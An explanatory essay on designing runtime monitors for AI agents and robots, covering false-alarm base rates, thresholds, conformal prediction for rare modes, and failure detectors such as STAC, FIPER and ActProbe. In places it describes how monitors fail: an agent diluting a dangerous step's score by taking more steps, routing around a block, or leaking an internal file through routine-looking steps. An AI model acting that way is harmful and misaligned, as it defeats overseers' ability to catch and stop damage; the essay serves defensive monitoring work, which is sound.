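Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor detects 90% of dangerous runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and 90 of those set off the alarm. So do 999 of the 99,900 safe runs. The share of alarms that are real is

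$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8\%.$$

Even if the monitor caught every dangerous run, the share of alarms that come from dangerous runs would rise only to 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of safe runs instead would raise it to 47%.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for a system that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. Because such requests are rare, they count false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

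It also matters whether the 1% applies to runs or to steps. If the monitor checks 50 steps in each run and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, 39% of safe runs will set it off. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting its thresholds from the highest score in each safe run, so a run counts as a false alarm if any step triggers one.

An alarm that is correct 8% of the time can still be worth acting on. If it warns of a harm of 1,000 that a pause would prevent, pausing avoids about 80 in expected harm, so it is worthwhile if the disruption it causes is less than that on the same scale. For a harm of 5, pausing avoids only about 0.4. The threshold should therefore depend on the size of the harm and how disruptive the response is, so a monitor with several possible responses needs several thresholds.

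### Looking closer, pausing and asking

The easiest response is to add a second, slower checker. Suppose it examines the 1,089 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms are real, although the two checks together catch only 81% of dangerous runs. These figures assume that the checkers make independent mistakes, but two models with similar training could easily misjudge the same runs.

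Kramár and colleagues built a version of this. Their first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and adds little computation. It classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide.

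Asking a person for approval is more disruptive, and the requests add up. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Anthropic found that people who see many such requests stop looking closely, so a monitor should ask only about irreversible actions or alarms that persist after a second check.

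Any response also has to finish before the harm happens. DreamGuard can hold an agent when suspicious evidence builds up, or block an action that looks immediately dangerous. Lin and colleagues tested it on SafetyDrift, a set of agent runs in which risk grows over several steps. DreamGuard stepped in before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead, and stopped 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages would fit a test with 27 safe runs, in which case the 3.7% is one run. With the same thresholds, it stopped 29.4% of safe runs on AgentDojo, so a team should reset the thresholds using its own agent's runs.

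If each step takes five seconds, a warning 3.63 steps ahead leaves about 18 seconds. A person who needs two minutes to respond will be too late unless the monitor pauses the agent before alerting them. Pausing is usually safe for an agent that is editing files, but stopping a car in the middle of a junction creates a new danger.

### Planning for several futures at once

Self-driving cars need a response that is safe before anyone knows which future is coming. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, describe an oncoming driver who may yield or may suddenly turn left across the car's path. A single plan that is safe in both cases makes the car brake. Contingency planning instead gives the car a shared first stretch that is safe in both cases, followed by a separate plan for each. The planner minimizes

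$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b})+\sum_{\lambda}p(\lambda)\,J_{\text{branch}}(\tau_{t_b:T},\lambda),$$

where $J$ is the cost of a stretch of the car's path, $\lambda$ is the other driver's intention, $t_b$ is the moment when the plans separate and $T$ is the end of the plan. The planner can add a limit on risk, and *Multi-modal Integrated Prediction and Decision-making with Adaptive Interaction Modality Explorations* (2024) suggests conditional value at risk for this purpose.

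Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, compared the approaches in 100 simulated merges into traffic.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely future only | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| One plan for the four likeliest futures | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Shared start, then two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% |

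Planning for only the most likely future caused collisions, and requiring one plan to work for every future made the car give up more often. The branching planner avoided both problems because it took into account that the car would learn more before it had to commit. Zero collisions in 100 trials is still consistent with a true collision rate of almost 3%.

It is hard to choose when the plans should separate. At one simulated intersection, the planner estimated that it would need 1.7 seconds to predict the other drivers' actions with enough confidence, but its preferred plans had to separate within 0.9 seconds to remain feasible. Bouzidi and colleagues' method replaced the faster of the two plans with a more cautious one that left time to wait. A monitor has a similar deadline, the last moment at which its response would still work. If the evidence will arrive after that, the monitor has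 to choose a response that leaves more time.

For the agent on the company's server, the plans for both futures could start by making the backup read-only for the next few steps. If the agent was only going to delete old files elsewhere, this disrupts almost nothing. If it was going to delete the backup, the attempt fails and reveals the agent's target. These driving studies didn't test software agents, but the same reasoning applies whenever a precaution causes this little disruption.

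While it waits, the monitor should update its probabilities. Mustafa and colleagues warn that the probabilities from prediction models are usually poor, so their planner revises them with Bayes' rule as it watches the other driver. Suppose the agent opens the backup folder in 60% of the runs that end in a deletion and in 5% of the others. If it opens the folder, the probability of a deletion rises from 1% to

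$$\frac{0.01\times0.6}{0.01\times0.6+0.99\times0.05}\approx 11\%.$$

### Averages inside the monitor

Many monitors use a language model as a judge to score each action, and repeated scores of the same action can vary. Averaging these scores is usually sound because they all estimate the same quantity. This differs from averaging over the various things the agent might do.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested two ways of getting a score from a language model that judges which of two answers to a question is better. The judge gives each possible score a probability, and the usual method keeps only the most likely score. Taking the mean of the distribution instead picked the better answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons between the methods. When judges scored each answer separately without first explaining their reasoning,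 using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The mean helps partly because it preserves slight preferences. On that benchmark, Llama's most likely scores for the two answers tied in 35% of cases, and the mean picked the correct answer in 69% of those. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring made its scores cluster more tightly, which often reduced accuracy. Lowering each score according to how far the distribution extended toward bad scores was slightly more accurate than using the plain mean, reaching 88.4% for GPT-4o.

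These judges rated the quality of answers, so the gains may differ for judges of dangerous actions. Averaging also cannot remove an error that every reading shares. If a judge reads a command as a harmless cleanup half the time and as the destruction of a backup the other half, the average score describes neither outcome. The disagreement is a reason to look closer, for example by checking what is in the folder the command would delete.

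Averaging scores along a transcript is riskier, because each step is a different event. Suppose one step scores 0.9 for danger and all the others score 0.02. In a run of 10 steps the average is 0.108, but in a run of 200 it is 0.024, barely above the 0.02 of a harmless run. An agent could therefore get a dangerous step past such a monitor by taking more steps.

Kramár and colleagues measured this dilution in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in long prompts. A probe that learned to give some tokens more weight still missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts.

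Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to contain one misleadingly high score. Two probes that used the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. With this change, the weighted probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

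Their probes read users' requests, but the same method could work on an agent's steps if the danger is concentrated in a few of them. It would miss danger that builds gradually. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and much later creates a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, and a short window never contains all three. DreamGuard therefore carries a summary of the whole run from step to step. It also combines a recent average with a longer-running one so that strong evidence in either can trigger the alarm.

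Adding up the risk of each step, as Pan and colleagues do with their shared budget, avoids dilution but penalizes long jobs. They recommend a budget of about 20. If each harmless step added 0.1 to the total, the agent would use up the budget in 200 steps.

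## Giving each kind of future its own error guarantee

Every alarm rule relies on numbers from a predictor, such as a 1% chance of deletion or a 3-meter gap to a cyclist, and those numbers can be wrong. Conformal prediction measures the predictor's errors on held-out cases and uses them to put a margin around its next forecast. The margin has a guaranteed error rate, however good or bad the predictor is.

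### A calibration with nine cases

Suppose a monitor forecasts how close a car will come to a cyclist. On nine recorded drives that played no part in training, its forecasts were off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6 meters. With $n$ held-out cases and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

For a 90% interval, $k=\lceil 10\times0.9\rceil=9$, so the margin is 1.6 meters. A forecast of 3 meters becomes an interval from 1.4 to 4.6 meters.

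This works because the error on a tenth drive is equally likely to take any rank among the ten errors. It falls outside the margin only if it is the largest, which happens one time in ten. For an 80% interval, $k$ is 8 and the margin shrinks to 1.1 meters. For a 95% interval, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the margin is infinite.

The argument requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new drive comes from the same process as the nine old ones. It doesn't require a bell curve or an accurate predictor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the predictions are then useless.

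The same method works for labels such as "asked for access." The error score is one minus the probability the predictor gave to the label that occurred, and the forecast lists every label whose score would be within the margin.

### How an average hides the rare mode

Suppose an agent asks for access after 95% of permission errors and deletes something after the other 5%, and the predictor correctly gives these probabilities every time. In 1,000 held-out cases, the error score is 0.05 for the 950 requests and 0.95 for the 50 deletions. The margin for 90% coverage is the 901st smallest score, which is 0.05, so the forecast lists only "asked for access." It is right 95% of the time, above the 90% target, but it misses every deletion.

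*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar danger in medicine, where a system could reach 90% coverage by listing only common, mild conditions and never a brain hemorrhage. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the paper reports coverage of 89.8% overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

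The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, using only its own held-out cases. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three sets of recorded paths with a 90% target.

| Paths | Worst class, calibrated together | Worst class, calibrated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ships near a harbor (3 classes) | 79.4% | about 92% |
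| Simulated paths (7 classes) | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| Robot arm tasks (12 classes) | 75.0% | 87.0% |

On the robot data, the average list grew from 1.13 to 1.25 labels. On the other two datasets its length barely changed.

A separate guarantee for each mode gives a monitor a minimum recall. Of all the runs that end in a deletion, at least 90% will have had "deleted something" on the forecast's list. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. In the permission-error example, separate calibration gives deletion its own margin of 0.95, so the forecast lists both labels every time. Listing both is correct, because nothing in that example shows which errors will lead to a deletion, but an alarm based on the list would go off after every permission error.

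### Scoring how well a future keeps a rule

A list of labels leaves out how close each future comes to breaking a rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, with terms such as "always," "eventually" and "until." It gives each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it.

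For the rule "always stay more than 5 meters from the other car," the robustness is the smallest value of the distance minus 5. If the distances over time are 12, 8, 6 and 9 meters, the robustness is 1. If the third distance were 3 meters, the robustness would be −2. "Always" takes the minimum over time because a single violation breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the maximum because the condition only has to hold once.

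The household robot's stove rule works the same way. If the robot may leave the lit stove unattended for at most ten minutes, returning after seven gives a robustness of 3, and returning after twelve gives −2.

When two rules must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their two values, even if those values are in different units. A robot with 3 minutes and 0.5 meters to spare gets 0.5, but it would get 3 if the same distance were given as 50 centimeters. Teams therefore need to put the rules on comparable scales first. Robustness also measures the margin by which a future keeps or breaks a rule, which may have little to do with how much harm follows.

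*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) introduces a monitor called QPM. A neural network uses the current state to predict a low and a high quantile of the robustness of possible futures. Conformal prediction then adjusts the interval between them. An interval entirely above zero suggests that the system will keep the rule, and one entirely below zero suggests that the system will break the rule. An interval that includes zero leaves the outcome uncertain.

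QPM gives one interval for all modes together. If a car may go straight with a robustness near 4 or make a forbidden turn with a robustness near −5, the interval has to stretch from one value to the other. It therefore includes zero and mostly covers values that neither maneuver produces.

### GenQPM, step by step

Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, addressed this with GenQPM, which produces a separate interval for each mode. It works as follows for a 90% target:

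1. Train a diffusion model on recorded trajectories, so that it can generate many possible futures from any state.
2. Generate futures from each state in a held-out calibration set.
3. Sort the generated futures by mode with a classifier, for example into left turns, right turns and going straight.
4. Compute the robustness of every generated future.
5. For each state and mode, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of these values, $q_{\text{lo}}$ and $q_{\text{hi}}$, as a first interval.
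6. Compare that interval with the robustness $r$ of the real held-out trajectories in the same mode. The error score is $$e=\max(q_{\text{lo}}-r,\; r-q_{\text{hi}}),$$ which is positive if $r$ is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.
7. For each mode, use the conformal recipe to find the margin $\tau$ from these scores. When the monitor runs, it generates and sorts new futures from the current state and reports $[q_{\text{lo}}-\tau,\; q_{\text{hi}}+\tau]$ for each mode.

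Suppose the generated right turns give a first interval from −6 to −4, and the margin for right turns is 0.5. The monitor then reports −6.5 to −3.5. For going straight, suppose the first interval is 2 to 5 and the margin is −0.2. The margin is negative because the first intervals were wider than necessary, so the monitor reports a narrower interval, 2.2 to 4.8. A person can then see that going straight is probably safe and turning right is not.

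A new rule requires new robustness values and margins, but the team does not have to retrain the diffusion model. QPM needs a newly trained network for a new rule, unless the rule combines ones it already covers.

The intervals do not include the probability of each mode. GenQPM would give the same interval for right turns, −6.5 to −3.5, whether the car turns right half the time or once in a million drives. A team could estimate each mode's probability from its share of the generated futures, but the conformal margin does not correct that share. An alarm based on violation probability therefore needs a separate, tested estimate of each mode's probability.

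The 90% coverage is also an average over all the states from which a mode can occur, so it could be 99% at quiet junctions and 60% at busy ones. Calibrating each type of junction separately would fix this but divide the data further.

### What the experiments found

Cairoli and colleagues tested GenQPM in simulation. In one task, a signal settled at one of three levels, and the rule required it to reach a high level and stay there. In the crossroad tasks, a car could go left, right or straight. Depending on the task, it had to avoid turning right, stay more than 5 meters from another car, or do both while also keeping clear of a pedestrian who could be hidden behind a tree. In the last task, an agent moved through a room with obstacles, taking one of four kinds of route, two of which were rare.

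The mode-blind baseline was the same method with all futures treated as one mode. The target was 90%.

| Task | Mode-blind width | Combined width of per-mode intervals | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level signal | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.9% |
| No right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Distance to other car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
| All crossroad rules | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
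| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

Separate intervals cut the combined width roughly in half when the modes had clearly different robustness values, because they left out the empty space between those values. For the distance rule, the combined width grew by 18%. Every future in the test satisfied that rule, and the modes' values were probably too close together to leave much empty space. A team can check its own recorded runs for such gaps before adopting the method.

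In Cairoli and colleagues' table, coverage is below the 90% target in five of the 16 modes, and the lowest figures are 86.2% and 86.6%. This contradicts their statement that the intervals always meet the target in each mode.

These shortfalls do not disprove the theorem, which concerns the average over many possible calibration sets. With one set of $n$ cases from a mode, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about

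$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}},$$

or two to three percentage points for 100 to 200 cases. Both low figures could be bad luck. On the other hand, Cairoli and colleagues drew new calibration states for each test state, which should have averaged out some of the luck.

Such shortfalls are common even with plenty of data. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated an image classifier 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 1,000 images. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets reached the 90% target. Stricter versions of the recipe reached the target with nearly every set, but produced longer lists (2.4 to 2.7 labels on average instead of 1.8). A monitor for irreversible harm should use a stricter version, since a team deploys only one calibration.

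### The cost of calibrating a rare mode

The margin is finite only if $k$ is no larger than the number of cases, which means that

$$n\ge\frac1\alpha-1.$$

A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases of the mode, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. If the mode occurs in 1% of runs, collecting these cases takes 900 runs on average for the 90% interval and 9,900 for the 99% interval. A team that stops at 900 runs has a 46% chance of collecting fewer than 9 cases, and would need about 1,440 runs for a 95% chance of collecting at least 9.

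These are the minimum numbers of cases for a finite interval, and an interval from so few cases is unreliable. With nine cases, the margin is the largest error seen. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that with ten cases and a 90% target, true coverage has about a 10.7% chance of being below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. For a mode that occurs in 1% of runs, collecting that many cases would take about 100,000 runs. As with restarts from saved errors, the cases should also come from many different jobs.

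Rare-event sampling can produce dangerous runs faster, but these runs come from a different distribution, so they are not exchangeable with ordinary ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes methods that reweight the calibration cases when the difference between the two distributions is known. As with importance sampling, a few cases with very large weights can dominate the result.

Another way to save runs is to pool modes. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues group classes whose error scores have similar distributions and calibrate each group together. A team might pool "deleted a file" with "deleted a volume" if its predictor makes similar errors on both. The guarantee then holds for the group as a whole, but only approximately for each mode in it. When a class has too few cases to group, their method gives it the margin calibrated on all classes together. This default is dangerous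 for a monitor because it averages over all modes again, which hides the rare ones.

Some compromise is unavoidable when data are scarce. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes margins between the pooled margin and the separate ones. These produce shorter lists than separate margins would, but give up some coverage of the rare classes.

### What to do with an infinite interval

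In the room with obstacles, the mode-blind interval looked precise because it was 1.09 wide and covered 93.5% of futures. The per-mode method's infinite average width shows that it had too little data for some of the rare routes. A single infinite interval makes the average infinite, so the table doesn't show how many states were affected. Not all of them could have been, because an infinite interval never misses and coverage on the rare routes was 86.2% and 88.0%.

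When a neural network sorted the routes in place of the exact rule, coverage on both rare routes rose to 100% because of infinite intervals, which give no information about safety. Coverage figures for rare modes are therefore meaningless without the interval widths.

Cairoli and colleagues attribute the infinite intervals to a diffusion model that does not capture the rare modes properly. By the formula above, too few real cases would also produce infinite intervals, even with a perfect model. A team needs to know which cause applies because the fixes differ. More runs fix a shortage of cases. A model that rarely generates a mode may instead need a way to generate that mode on request, as Cairoli and colleagues suggest.

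An infinite interval always extends below zero, so a monitor that raised an alarm for every such interval would raise alarms constantly. It would be more useful to report "no reliable estimate for this mode" and take a precaution that disrupts little, such as making the backup read-only. The team could also report an interval with a lower confidence level, since an 80% interval needs only four cases. The worst response is to leave the mode out of the report, because readers could assume it is safe.

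### Wrong labels and missing ones

The guarantee applies to the modes as the classifier labels them. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 10 deletions, and the classifier labels four of them "routine cleanup," along with 500 real cleanups. The intervals for that label could miss all four deletions and still cover more than 99% of its runs.

A learned classifier did well when the modes were common. For the three-level signal, its combined width was 10.82, compared with 10.80 for the exact rule. But Cairoli and colleagues note that coverage can miss the target when calibration runs are sorted by the classifier and test runs by their true labels. Someone should therefore check the labels by hand for every dangerous mode and for a sample of the harmless ones.

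A mode can also be too broad. If "going straight" includes futures where a pedestrian steps out and futures where nobody does, its interval again has to cover both and the gap between them. Splitting the mode makes the intervals more informative but leaves fewer cases for each.

Modes that nobody listed are a harder problem. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, show that standard conformal methods assume that every possible label has already appeared. If the next label may be new, coverage can fall to

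$$1-\alpha-P(\text{new label}).$$

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next run has an unseen label is the number of labels seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 12 kinds of behavior each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the next run has about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind, which could reduce coverage from a 99% target to 97.8%.

When the next label may be new, Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding to the list a "joker" that stands for all unseen labels. In a monitor, the joker could trigger a closer look, but it can't have a robustness interval because nobody knows what the new behavior would be. The estimate also depends on detailed records, because a team that files every oddity under "something else" can't count how many kinds appeared only once.

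### When the agent changes

A new model version, tool or set of instructions can invalidate the old calibration, because new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Long and colleagues calibrated their classifier on clean images and tested it on noisy ones. With a 90% target, coverage was 87% under the mildest noise and 50% under the strongest.

A change does little damage if it barely affects the predictor's errors. Long and colleagues also predicted cars' positions six seconds ahead in Boston and Singapore by assuming constant speed and heading. The error that 90% of forecasts stayed below was 23.7 meters in one city and 23.9 meters in the other, so margins from either city would have worked in the other.

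A team that expects a change can widen the margins in advance. In an experiment in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), only the version with a wider margin reached its 80% target. But the team has to guess how large the change will be. In Long and colleagues' tests, the allowance for change was fixed, so every method lost coverage as the images got worse.

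When a new road user appears, GenQPM recalibrates using simulated futures for it. This is quick, but the guarantee depends on how realistic the simulations are.

The monitor itself can also cause the change. If it blocks a deletion, the agent may look for another route, and recordings made without the monitor won't include that reaction. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that coverage nearly holds under this kind of feedback if retraining brings the predictor close to a stable point, where it fits the data that its own use produces. For an agent, this means calibrating on runs in which the monitor could intervene.

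After deployment, the team can count how often real outcomes fall outside the predicted intervals. If coverage of a mode drops from 90% to 50%, the team would see about five misses in ten cases instead of one. But a mode that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 1,000 runs to produce ten cases, so the team should recalibrate after every planned change to the agent rather than wait for misses to add up.

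## Monitoring robots that have several good ways to act

A monitor can also raise false alarms because an agent has several safe options, which is a risk with robots that learn from human demonstrations. If some people picked up a mug from the side and others from above, the robot's policy (the program that turns camera images into movements) may learn to do either. Many such policies are generative models, so they can produce quite different actions when sampled several times in the same situation.

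Suppose a monitor samples 100 planned hand positions and measures them along one line. For a healthy robot, half are at −10 cm for a grasp from the side, and half are at +10 cm for a grasp from above. For a robot confused by an unusual mug, they are spread evenly between −10 and +10 cm. The standard deviation is 10 cm for the healthy robot and 5.8 cm for the confused one, so plain variance wrongly ranks the healthy robot as more uncertain. Distance from the mean has the same problem, because every healthy plan is 10 cm from the mean and no confused plan is farther away.

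If the team sets the alarm threshold on tasks with one good solution, the monitor will go off at every mug, even when the robot succeeds. If it sets the threshold on successful mug runs instead, the threshold rises above 10 cm and the monitor misses the confused robot's failure.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports this second pattern in a variance monitor calibrated on successful runs. In a simulated task where two robot arms close a box, the monitor raised false alarms on only 4% of successful runs but caught only 26% of failures. Variety among good actions was probably not the only cause, since this task offers fewer choices than some others in the paper.

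### Action chunks

Many of these policies plan in action chunks, which are short sequences of future actions, such as hand velocities for the next 16 time steps. The robot carries out the first few actions, looks again and plans a new chunk. If it carries out eight actions from each chunk, the first plan covers steps 0 to 15 and the second covers steps 8 to 23. Both plans include steps 8 to 15, so a monitor can check whether they agree.

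Comparing one sampled chunk with the next can mislead, because a policy that is equally happy with two grasps will produce disagreeing samples half the time. STAC, the detector that Agia and colleagues proposed, compares whole distributions instead. Each time the robot plans, STAC samples 32 chunks, or 256 in tasks with more variety. One version measures the distance between the earlier plans $a$ and the later plans $b$, over the steps they share, as

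$$D=E[k(a,a')]+E[k(b,b')]-2E[k(a,b)],$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for similar plans and close to 0 for very different ones. If $k$ is exactly 1 for two plans with the same grasp and 0 otherwise, the mug example gives these distances:

| Earlier plans | Later plans | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half side, half above | Half side, half above | 0 |
| Half side, half above | All side | 0.5 |
| All side | All above | 2 |

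STAC's score therefore stays low when a policy keeps both options open and rises sharply when the policy reverses its plan. The score also rises somewhat when the policy commits to one grasp, even though committing is healthy.

STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. Agia and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

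They compared STAC with monitors based on variance, unfamiliar observations and how well the policy could reconstruct its own actions. To cause failures, they changed the sizes or positions of objects. In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm.)

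In the box task, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successes, but two of the simpler reconstruction-type scores did almost as well. Monitors that detect unfamiliar observations did much worse on boxes of unusual sizes, where they flagged every successful run because the box was unfamiliar, even though the robot closed it.

### Calm failures

A policy that sticks to a harmful or useless plan can look consistent. In one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, robots had to cover an object with a cloth but tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the object. In tests where this kind of failure dominated, STAC detected only 44% of failures.

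They therefore paired STAC with a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, called Sentinel, caught 93% of these failures, and its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. The video made a difference in the box task, where GPT-4o flagged every run as a failure when given only the latest image.

The two checks also complemented each other when a real robot had to push a chair under a table, in 10 successful and 10 failed runs:

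| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video check | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| STAC and video check | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

GPT-4o took 14 seconds to answer on average, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit someone. Current models may be faster. A progress check could also miss a robot that finishes its task but breaks something on the way. The prompt mentioned unsafe actions, but in the tests a run counted as a failure only if the robot did not complete the task.

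Agia and colleagues say that their system detects failures as they happen and does not aim to predict them.

### Entropy instead of variance

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector intended to give earlier warnings. It combines a score for the robot's planned actions with a score for what the robot observes.

The action score is based on entropy. For each future time step in the chunk, FIPER divides the space of hand positions into cells and counts the share $p_c$ of sampled plans that fall in each cell $c$. It then computes

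$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

and adds up the results over the chunk. In the mug example with 2 cm cells, the healthy robot's plans fill two cells and have an entropy of 1 bit. The confused robot's plans fill about ten cells and have an entropy of about 3.3 bits. Entropy ranks the two robots correctly because it ignores how far apart the cells are.

Entropy still rises with the number of good options. Six equally good choices have an entropy of 2.6 bits, not far below the confused robot's 3.3. The threshold therefore has to be based on successful runs that include moments with several good options.

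The observation score is the size of the difference between two neural networks' outputs. The first network has random, fixed weights, and the second learns to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The outputs closely match on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones.

FIPER adds up each score over a recent time window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Neither an unfamiliar object alone nor brief uncertainty about how to act in a familiar scene triggers it. The thresholds again come from 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

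Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, PushT, pushing a chair and folding a rope into a pretzel. Averaged over the tasks, its balanced accuracy was 78%. STAC had 68%, and the best of the other three earlier detectors had 69%. The results depended heavily on how the two scores were combined and how the thresholds were set:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successes |
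|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Simple, time-varying | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either score is high | Simple, time-varying | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |

The main results use the version in the first row, whose threshold has no guarantee. On PushT, this version raised an alarm on 56% of successful runs. The conformal version had the same average accuracy, but it detected failures later, after 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%.

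Römer and colleagues set target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, but even the conformal version averaged 16% across them. Its guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, and most of the test runs used changed objects or positions.

They attribute STAC's lower accuracy to the moment of commitment (the second row of the mug table), when STAC can wrongly signal inconsistency. The comparison is not entirely fair to STAC, because they added up its distances over a short window instead of the whole run. In a separate comparison, whole-run totals were more accurate but gave much later warnings. Failed runs tend to last longer, so their totals grow larger whether or not the robot behaves oddly, which may explain some of STAC's original success.

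FIPER can miss failures in familiar scenes. If a robot in an ordinary kitchen confidently reaches for a mug in a way that knocks over a glass, the observation score and the entropy are both low, so FIPER raises no alarm. A rare harmful option would also barely raise the entropy, since a second mode with a 1% chance adds only 0.08 bits per time step.

### One plan at a time

Sampling up to 256 chunks at every step may be too slow for a large policy. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the chunk that the robot is about to carry out. Its detector computes the mean squared difference between this chunk and the previous one over the steps they share, and the size of the current chunk (the square root of the sum of its squared action values). Sudden large corrections often come before a failure.

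A small neural network estimates the probability of failure from the elapsed time, a description of the task, and the history of these two numbers. Unlike STAC and FIPER, it learns from labeled failures as well as successes, with 50 runs per task in the main tests. The alarm goes off when the highest probability so far passes a conformal threshold. The default target is a 15% false-alarm rate, so false alarms would outnumber real ones if failures were rare.

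Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe in simulation with four general-purpose robot policies on household and tabletop tasks. They measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, with scores based on only the first quarter of each run. Random guessing would give 50%. ActProbe averaged 75.8%, compared with 71.1% for the strongest baseline, which uses the policy's internal activations. ActProbe led by 9 points on tasks that neither detector had trained on, but the baseline did better on some familiar tasks.

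The results on a real robot were poor. Huang and colleagues took a detector trained and calibrated in simulation and applied it to a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. The detector judged 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with 5 for the baseline that reads activations and 1 for a version of STAC that samples a single chunk. The better of two trivial monitors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would have been right on at least 12 runs. Huang and colleagues report only the number of correct judgments, so we can't tell whether most of the errors were false alarms or missed failures.

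ActProbe would probably miss a robot that moves smoothly toward the wrong object, because the robot's action chunks are consistent with each other and ordinary in size. It could also miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training runs.

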